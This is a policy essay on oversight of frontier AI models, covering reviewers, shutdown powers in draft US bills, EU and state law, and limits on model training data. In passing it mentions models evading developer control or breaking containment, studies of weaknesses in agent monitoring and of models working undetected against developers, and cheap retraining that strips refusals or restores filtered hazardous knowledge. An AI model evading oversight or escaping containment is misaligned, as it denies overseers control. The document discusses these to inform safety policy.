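Staged release depends on the company keeping control of the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone in one evening because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If the company had published the weights, users anywhere could have kept running their own copies, removed the classifiers, and trained the model to stop refusing requests.

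The reported exemption for open-source models is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the government would review models that companies can still correct after release but skip those that nobody can. One defence is that the strongest models have mostly been closed, so reviewing open ones would burden small developers for little benefit, but this holds only while open models remain well behind. Under a rule based on capability, the government would review an open model only once it became dangerous.

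A developer that wants to publish the weights of a powerful model could first offer the model through its own servers. Several months of use would reveal many ordinary faults before the release became permanent. A good safety record during that time would show that the model and its safeguards worked together, but not that the model was safe without them. The reviewer would still have to test a version without refusals or filters, and give testers time to train it further, because anyone with the published weights could make the same changes.

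Hosted models need further reviews because the company can keep changing them. The American AI Security Act covers deployment after "substantial modifications", but people will disagree about what that phrase includes. More training clearly counts, and new tools or a weaker filter should too. De Mooy points out that later training can change a model's abilities with very little compute, so a test based only on the compute used would miss some important updates.

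Repairs need different treatment. Anthropic had a new classifier in place when the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, 18 days after imposing them. If a company had to wait 30 days for permission to install a stricter filter, a known weakness would stay open longer than it took to fix. The law could let companies tighten safeguards immediately and have the NSA test them afterwards. Loosening safeguards is riskier. Anthropic intends to adjust its new classifier to block fewer harmless requests, and a reviewer should check that change before users get it.

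## Who decides, and what they can order

It takes technical skill and access to the model to judge whether a loosened filter is still safe, and legal authority to order the company to tighten it again. At present, the people with the most skill lack that authority, and few of the officials who have it are equipped to judge the evidence.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write that at most AI companies an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They want each company to state publicly who can stop a system and when they got that power, to show that somebody has used or tested it, and to give figures that outsiders can check. A company could sign a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop a system, without waiting for a law to require it.

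### Five kinds of reviewer

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for regulation modelled on the FAA. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects, so the proposal resembles the FAA mainly in giving the government the final decision.

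In July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body based on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral, AI developers would pay for the new body, and independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States, even if it was foreign or had open weights.

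The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day. Brokers have to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, but Hassabis's body would start without similar power over its members. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, noted that comparable international bodies worked because those who ignored them faced a real penalty. The plan also doesn't explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

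Several bills rely on accredited auditors, which they call independent verification organisations. The government licenses or registers these firms, and the developer usually chooses and pays one. Using private firms could add staff faster than a government agency can hire them, but hardly any such firms exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be quicker and more independent than building a private auditing industry from nothing.

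In its August blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes starting with the government and bringing in auditors later. Auditors could eventually help judge whether a company follows its own safety framework, but only the government would judge whether that framework meets federal standards. A standing team would examine each developer's practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks, while other officials tested the models.

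The auditors would be introduced in three phases. At first, the government would do every examination. Once enough accredited auditors existed in a field such as biology, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government's examiners. In the last phase, two auditors would examine each developer, one that the developer chose and one that the government assigned. The government would still do some examinations in every field so it could check the auditors' work and take over if they failed.

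| Reviewer | Access | Expertise | Independence | Legal power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal agency | Whatever the law grants | Has to compete with AI companies for staff | Independent of companies, but not of the president | Can block or reverse a release |
| Industry-funded body | Models, up to 30 days before release | Can pay well if companies fund it well | Mostly independent board, company money | None at first |
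| Accredited auditors | Records, staff and models, as the law requires | Too few qualified firms so far | Weak if the developer chooses and pays them | Can report a danger, but not stop it |
| Embedded evaluators | Close to an employee's | High, but very few people | Depend on the company's invitation | None |
| Government examiners with auditors in support | Standing access, plus tests of models | Government core, with auditors adding capacity | Shared fee fund and rotation | Government can impose penalties and emergency halts |

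Embedded evaluators have the best access but the least power. They are useful where the law already lets someone else act on their findings, and otherwise they depend on publicity for those findings to have an effect.

### What embedded evaluators have published

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had received access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can also say publicly what kind of material Anthropic redacted and whether METR agrees with the redactions. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's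 permission to publish.

The six appear to have published nothing by early December. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from a separate project that began earlier. The report shows what deep access can add, because METR's view of the obstacles to further progress changed several times during the work. But Anthropic's heavy redactions mean the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it should, as Infobae reported.

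The first published results of embedding come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to the company from 21 July to 11 August to study its system for monitoring its own agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the weaknesses they found, and the public got a broad summary in October. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and that the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

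On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on whether models could work against their developers undetected. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

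Evaluators can publish an unwelcome result without being embedded in a company. In May, METR's *Review of Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR objected to a staff survey's small sample and vague questions, and to an argument that overlooked how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. No regulator had the power to make Anthropic redo the analysis.

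Six people are also very few for a company of Anthropic's size. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that evaluators with employee-level access have as much to read as an employee, on top of running their own tests. His point is sound, though his company sells security services. The embedded team will only have time for a few questions, so when it doesn't report a danger, the reason will often be that nobody had time to look for it.

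### Powers already in force

The European Commission has the strongest powers designed for frontier models. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and require access to the source code. It can order a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. Since 2 August 2026, it has also been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

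A provider doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission must first notice a problem and then establish it, and users may have had the model for months by then. The Commission's market powers also give it little control over a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

California relies on disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. All three states can punish a developer for breaking these laws, but none of the laws lets an official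 order a dangerous model off the market.

Courts might restrict testing under other laws. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop the company from testing advanced models further until it has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A judge who granted that request would have more direct control over OpenAI's research than any American regulator has, but would have no technical staff to help.

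### What Congress is considering

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on larger developers. A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it follows its framework. One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a licensed auditor to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate. The auditor would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

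The Secretary could then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a provisional order that lasts 45 days and a final order that lasts 90, which the Secretary could renew only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court. Each violation of an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

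Under Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico reported on 16 October, the Commerce Department would instead have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to stop a model. The judge could do so only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

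| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 2026, under revision | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September, no published text | The government, subject to a court challenge | When it judges certain models unsafe |
| National AI Charter Act | Framework, 1 October | Federal authorities | Before release without approval, or later by a shutdown order |
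| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, October | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 people, from three sources |
| SAFE AI Act | Outline, 19 November | Federal government | Serious and immediate danger |

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating the Senate draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

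The SAFE AI Act, proposed by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Jacobs, 2026) calls the Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so states could adopt stricter rules. In November, the three were still asking experts for comments on the text.

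Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan goes furthest. AI companies valued at $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need one from a new authority, and all would have to seek reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could trigger a shutdown directly. Companies could not own both AI models and the infrastructure that runs them. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter.

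A separate House bill would let the government order emergency shutdowns, and companies that refused would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million in computing to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* from Rep. Lieu's office.

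Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original bill would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of self-improvement. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, so they will still need some Republican support. They will also need President Trump's signature or two-thirds majorities to override his veto.

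### When a hold is worth its cost

Someone with the power to stop a model must still decide when to use it. A simple rule compares the harm that a hold is likely to avert with the cost of the delay:

Hold the model if p × H > D

Holding back a model is worthwhile if pH > D, where p is the chance that the hold averts the harm, H is the size of the harm, and D is the cost of the delay. Suppose a new model is worth $20 million a day to its developer and customers, so a 30-day hold costs $600 million. If the feared harm is $1 billion, the hold is worthwhile only if p exceeds 60 per cent. If the harm is $100 billion, p needs to exceed only 0.6 per cent.

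The value of p is usually lower than the chance that the model would cause the harm, because a hold may not prevent that harm. If a model has a 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a month's work has a 50 per cent chance of fixing the fault, p is 2 per cent. If a rival has already published an equally dangerous model, p may be close to zero.

At $20 million a day, the chance needed for different holds is:

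| Length of hold | Cost of delay | Harm of $1 billion | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $100 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 days | $60 million | 6% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 30 days | $600 million | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 45 days | $900 million | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 90 days | $1.8 billion | Never worthwhile | 18% | 1.8% |

Officials can justify a very short hold on much weaker evidence than a long one would need. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Three days may be too short to fix a fault, but it gives officials time to find out whether the fault is real.

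The calculation also helps to test the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's draft. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't stop a model that might kill only a few people. The threshold is close to what the rule gives for a month-long suspension of a leading model, because p would have to exceed 60 per cent to justify a suspension for any smaller harm. It makes much less sense for a cheap order. Suppose a stricter filter costs $5 million and has a 10 per cent chance of preventing $200 million in damage. Its expected benefit is $20 million, four times its cost, but officials couldn't use the emergency power to order it because the harm is below $1 billion. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has nearly the same threshold and the same fault. A better law would let officials order small precautions for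 smaller harms.

### Burden of proof and missed deadlines

Suppose officials think that holding a model for a month has a 2 per cent chance of averting a $100 billion harm, and that the delay would cost $600 million. The expected saving is $2 billion, so they should hold the model. If the law required them to show that the hold would probably avert the harm, they would have to wait until that chance passed 50 per cent. By then, the expected loss would be $50 billion, more than 80 times the cost of the delay.

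Phrases such as "foreseeable, imminent risk" don't specify how probable the harm must be, so one judge may accept a 2 per cent chance as foreseeable while another dismisses it as speculation. The law should state that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability officials must show. It should also require evidence for their estimate, because otherwise anyone could justify a hold by imagining a large enough disaster. For a possible harm of $100 trillion, the rule would stop a model for a month over a chance of six in a million, which is too small for anyone to measure.

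Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft require the government to justify a halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend a model first and defend the order afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the model would normally stay in use until a judge had ruled. If the hearing took two weeks, suspending the model first would risk two weeks of unnecessary delay, and waiting for the ruling would risk two more weeks of harm. For the very large harms these bills address, wrongly leaving a model in use is usually worse than wrongly suspending it.

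A missed deadline raises the same problem. OpenAI's plan for federal rules would let a company release its model if CAISI, the government's testing centre, failed to finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the strength of the requirement would then depend on CAISI's staffing. A lobbyist could weaken oversight by getting CAISI's budget cut, without changing the law. If the company instead had to wait for CAISI to finish, officials could punish it by delaying the tests.

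Neither default suits every model. Suppose tests of a model have found nothing alarming, and the chance that waiting another month would avert a $100 billion disaster is perhaps 0.1 per cent. Releasing the model has an expected cost of $100 million, well below the $600 million cost of waiting. If early tests have found something alarming and the chance is 2 per cent, release has an expected cost of $2 billion. A law could let the company proceed at the deadline unless the reviewer had filed a written warning. The warning would extend the hold for a fixed time, and a court could review it. Under a similar provision in ARI's plan, when the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute, the company stops until the parties resolve the dispute.

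### Capture, favouritism and expertise

A reviewer that depends on the companies it reviews may start to serve their interests, a problem known as capture. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators if the payment didn't depend on the result. But an evaluator that wants to keep a client still has a reason to be lenient. ARI would have developers pay into a fund that the regulator runs, limit how much of an auditor's income could come from one developer, and rotate auditors and government examiners. If two examinations of the same developer differed sharply, the regulator would investigate.

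A limit on the share of an auditor's income that can come from one developer will be hard to set. If an auditor's only clients are five frontier developers that each give it the same amount of work, it gets 20 per cent of its income from each. A lower limit would force it to find other work, and a higher one would let it depend heavily on a single client. Assigning auditors to developers is a better protection, because a developer then can't reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

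METR avoids the payment problem by relying on donations, although AI companies give it access and computing credits, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report suggests that this arrangement doesn't guarantee lenient findings. Still, a company can stop inviting an evaluator, so the law should give reviewers a right of access that the company can't withdraw.

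Staff also move between the two sides. According to Ziosi and colleagues' report on California's law, one contributor has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives the companies' incident reports. There is no evidence that any of them acted improperly. The field is small, and companies often want to hire the people who understand frontier models well enough to review them. ARI would restrict such moves, which would reduce conflicts of interest but could make a reviewer's job less attractive.

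A government with the power to stop models could also use that power against its critics. In early 2026, the Pentagon banned Anthropic and declared it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued, claiming the designation violated its rights to free speech and due process, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond With a Law*. In June, the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. The R Street Institute warned that this had created a "standing policy tool" that officials could use against any company that became inconvenient.

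The same history supports passing a law, because officials can already stop a model through powers written for other purposes, with few procedures to protect the developer. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency process the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk, and Congress would receive a copy of each order. An administration could still misuse the power, or threaten to use it, but a company that received a written order with an expiry date could challenge that order in court.

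Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court for a halt, so an administration could also favour a dangerous company by never asking. Lawmakers could let state attorneys general petition the same court, or require the department to explain in writing why it had rejected an evaluator's warning. Both changes would let the company's critics act without giving them the power to stop a model themselves.

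Lack of expertise is a stronger objection for now. CAISI has a small budget, and even METR struggled to interpret Anthropic's data after 11 weeks with it. ARI argues that the government can maintain deep expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously, so its limit will be the volume of work. This seems too optimistic because some of the tests reviewers need don't exist. More money would help with both expertise and workload. An earlier House proposal, from which the FRONTIER Act took its main provisions, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, according to LawAI.

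Weak expertise in government is also a poor reason to leave the decision to the companies, which know their models best but have the most to gain from a release. Judges know much less about AI than the government or the companies, yet they routinely decide technical disputes by hearing experts and applying rules about who must prove what. The workable division is for specialists to examine the model, an official to issue a short-term order based on their evidence, and a court to decide whether the order should continue.

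### Anthropic's essays and its draft bill

The best test of Anthropic's sincerity is the draft bill it gave to Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who later told readers to judge the company by its lobbying, called the October draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He saw improvements in it, including auditors who work continuously and have better access to information. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns, and it would give officials almost no power to write detailed rules. In posts quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock argued that new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act because political support for safety had grown since July.

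The draft also falls short of what Anthropic had said it wanted. In June, Anthropic opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's proposed framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That framework covered four dangers, including automated AI research. The October draft drops automated AI research from the grounds for stopping a model, but it would still override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

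Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wants. He wrote that the risk threshold came from California law, that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws. He also pointed to provisions responding to the summer's incidents, which would let a court halt internal use as well as release and require companies to report any model that broke containment and reached outside systems.

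Thezvi answered that a dangerous model should be taken down first and argued over in court afterwards. He suspects that Anthropic was protecting its business from government enforcement. Bullock suggests, more generously, that someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken the shutdown power if they didn't trust the administration to use it responsibly. Anthropic had more reason than most companies to distrust the administration. But distrust doesn't explain why the draft would override state laws, which would remove a check on the same administration.

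Timing may explain some of the difference. Six weeks after the draft leaked, Amodei published a broader legislative outline that would let states exceed the federal minimum in most areas. Trahan's revised bill reportedly does the same and adds audits of self-improvement. Anthropic's lobbyists will soon have to decide whether to support a bill that is closer to Amodei's outline than to their own draft.

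## Limiting the information an AI system can gather

Under most proposals so far, reviewers measure what a model can do and then decide whether anyone may use it. A regulator could also limit the information available to the model. A model whose training data included nothing about dangerous viruses is less useful to someone who wants to make one, and an assistant that can't open personnel files can't reveal what is in them.

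A rule could limit what a model learns in training, what it can look up or observe in use, or what it keeps between uses. Different people control each of these, at different stages:

| Limit on | Example | Who could enforce it | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning | Removing virology papers from the training data | The developer, with an auditor or regulator checking; whoever holds the data | Before and during training |
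| Looking up or observing | Blocking access to a virus database or to staff records | The company running the model, its customers and data-protection authorities | Before release, and whenever someone connects a new source |
| Keeping | Erasing an assistant's notes after each task | The company storing the notes, and data-protection authorities | Throughout use |

The limits also depend on one another. A developer can remove a fact from the training data, but a user may be able to restore it with a web search.

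### Filtering the training data

Filtering removes dangerous facts from the training data before a model is trained on them. Refusal training comes after the model has learned those facts, and anyone with the weights can undo it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter to remove hazardous biology documents from training data. Software first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on hazardous topics. About 92 per cent of documents passed this search and went into the training data. A small classifier then read the rest and rejected those it rated as hazardous. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the training compute. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, about 8 per cent of the main training documents.

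The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and tested them on harmless questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer was right 46 per cent of the time, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

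They then retrained the models on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Even retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles disabled one of those added safeguards, but it didn't bring back the filtered knowledge.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attack of ten thousand steps would cost only about $50 in computing. The attacker would also need suitable text, and O'Brien and colleagues think getting it may become the main obstacle. The dataset they used, along with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

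The models were also small. By the 6 × N × D formula, training one took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1/440 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Whether filtering works for frontier models therefore depends on how its effect changes with model size.

### Newer tests on larger and smaller models

Two studies from 2026 found that filtering has more effect on larger models. In one of them, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent was about a thirtieth of the compute. Filtering words and phrases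 slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject, but not of other sciences.

Rathi and Radford found that, after refusal training, models that never had the medical words in their training data refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did. For medical questions, this counters the worry that a filtered model may not understand a dangerous request well enough to refuse it.

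Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, while performance on other proteins barely changed. But retraining the largest model on the missing proteins, which cost $47 to $79, restored its ability to predict viral sequences.

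In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make the damage harder to repair. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them once every 50 training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker needed 2.09 million tokens to bring their billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

That is a twentyfold improvement on a very low base. Training a model of that size on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which one A100 chip running at full speed can do in about 40 seconds. The model remained worse than the filtered one on medical questions after a longer attack, so this measure may understate the protection. Even so, a regulator shouldn't accept filtering as enough reason to let a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model. Filtering is more useful for hosted models,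 because users can't retrain them freely.

### Knowledge that comes back, and defenders who need it

Filtering can't stop a model from using facts that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models then did well. A safeguard added after training blocked much of this, but every defence failed when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the summaries.

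A company that hosts a model can control its search tools as well as its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the model to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. The company could then grant or remove access without retraining the model. If the model's weights are open, however, users can connect it to whatever they like.

A model may also work out what its developer removed. In the protein experiments, filtering greatly reduced the largest model's ability to predict the effects of mutations in retroviruses, but hardly changed its predictions for the virus family that includes influenza. Perhaps the model inferred enough from other proteins, or perhaps the unfiltered model had learned little about influenza to begin with. Removing a topic from the data therefore doesn't guarantee a useful reduction in ability. A frontier model that can reason through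 a long problem might fill larger gaps than these small models could.

The same gaps can hurt defenders. A vaccine developer needs much of the virology that an attacker needs, and the overlap is at least as large in cybersecurity. Training a separate model for each group of users would solve this but would be very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) instead put each sensitive subject into its own removable part of one model. They tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. An approved virologist could use the model with the virology part switched on, while the public version would leave it out. In their setting with five sets of abilities, this cost a fifth as much as training five filtered models.

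In models with up to 5 billion parameters, removing a part worked about as well as filtering. However, the attackers in these tests could retrain the models on only about half a million tokens, so a determined attacker might do better. Someone also has to decide who counts as a defender, which raises the same problems of favouritism as choosing trusted partners for an early release.

Governments could misuse filtering too. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods for removing hazardous content can suppress any information someone dislikes. If a censor filters a public dataset, developers who train on it may spread the gaps without knowing. The best protection is for developers to publish the categories of material they remove and let outsiders check samples. Several frontier developers already report filtering for harmful content,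 but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked. A regulator could ask for those details before a training run, when the filter is still easy to correct.

### Grading biological data

If data is the attacker's main obstacle, controlling the data may matter more than filtering any one model. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what an AI system could learn from each kind of data:

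| Level | What a model could learn | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BDL-0 | Nothing on the levels below | Most biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Genomes and protein structures |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive or avoid detection | Measurements of which species' tissues a virus binds to |
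| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease or resist immunity and drugs | Genomes labelled with these effects |
| BDL-4 | How a potential pandemic virus could become worse than its known natural forms | Data on variants shown to spread more easily |

BDL-0 data would stay open, and controls would tighten with each level. Data holders could limit downloads, record who opened a file and plant fake records that reveal a thief. For the most sensitive data, researchers would work in a "trusted research environment", sending their code to a secure computer that holds the data. Only checked results could leave. If researchers trained a model on highly hazardous data there, they couldn't take its weights out.

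The proposal has no legal force, and Bloomfield and colleagues call the levels preliminary. They assume that a model needs laboratory measurements of what a virus does in order to learn the most dangerous skills. They acknowledge that some models already use genome sequences alone to predict how well a virus will survive and reproduce. If that approach improves, restricting the measurements will achieve less. The proposal covers only newly created data, so attackers could still use data that is already public.

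The plan to restrict data also faces a political obstacle. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts it with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to speed up research by training AI on massive scientific datasets. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grading access to the finished tools instead. This avoids restricting data but does little about someone who trains a new tool.

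*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) was written by a supporter of such controls but raises a practical objection. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, but someone has to decide when an outbreak is significant. Scientists published the first genome of the COVID-19 virus nearly three weeks before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. If the exception had depended on that declaration, vaccine researchers could have lost those weeks. Data on a new pathogen should probably stay open until an authority has had time to grade it.

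### Data-protection law as an existing limit

European law already limits the information that AI systems can gather about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies at every stage, from collecting training data to storing an assistant's notes. Four of its rules matter most here:

| Rule | What it requires | Example with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose limitation | Use data only for the purpose given when collecting it, or a compatible one | A clinic can't freely reuse appointment records to train a sales assistant |
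| Data minimisation | Use no more data than the purpose needs | A scheduling tool sees when staff are free, but not whom they are meeting |
| Storage limitation | Keep identifiable data no longer than necessary | An assistant's notes on a customer expire when the case closes |
| Erasure | Delete a person's data on request, under certain conditions | A company removes unlawfully collected posts from its training data |

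How these rules apply to a trained model is less clear, since it contains billions of numbers and no list of names. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national authorities, addressed this in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Authorities must judge this case by case and can't simply accept a developer's claim.

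Many developers rely on "legitimate interest" to justify using personal data without consent. They must identify a lawful and specific interest, show that no less intrusive method would serve it, and weigh it against the rights of the people concerned. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) lists measures that can help, such as excluding sensitive websites and those that prohibit automated collection, and waiting between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object.

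If a developer breaks the law, a national authority can fine it, restrict the processing or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if that is proportionate. A company that uses someone else's model should check whether the developer trained it unlawfully. But if the developer has truly made the model anonymous, the earlier breach shouldn't make later use of the model unlawful.

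This gives data-protection authorities a stronger power than most AI regulators have, but its purpose is to protect personal data, which doesn't include virus genomes or designs for malicious software. The GDPR can stop a company from training on medical records, but it doesn't stop the company from training on the most dangerous material in virology.

### Orders to delete a model

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, but its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has ordered several companies to delete models. The FTC relies largely on a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so its cases usually begin with a company misleading its users.

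Everalbum, for example, ran a photo storage app called Ever. In 2017, it added a feature, on by default, that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum later told users it would apply face recognition only if they chose it, although most of them couldn't turn it off until April 2019. The company extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and used the result to develop face recognition for business customers. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

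Everalbum settled, and the FTC made the order final in May 2021. The company paid no fine, but it had to delete the photos from closed accounts, the face data it had created without consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. It also had to confirm the deletions in a sworn statement. If a company could delete the photos but keep the model, it would still profit from collecting them.

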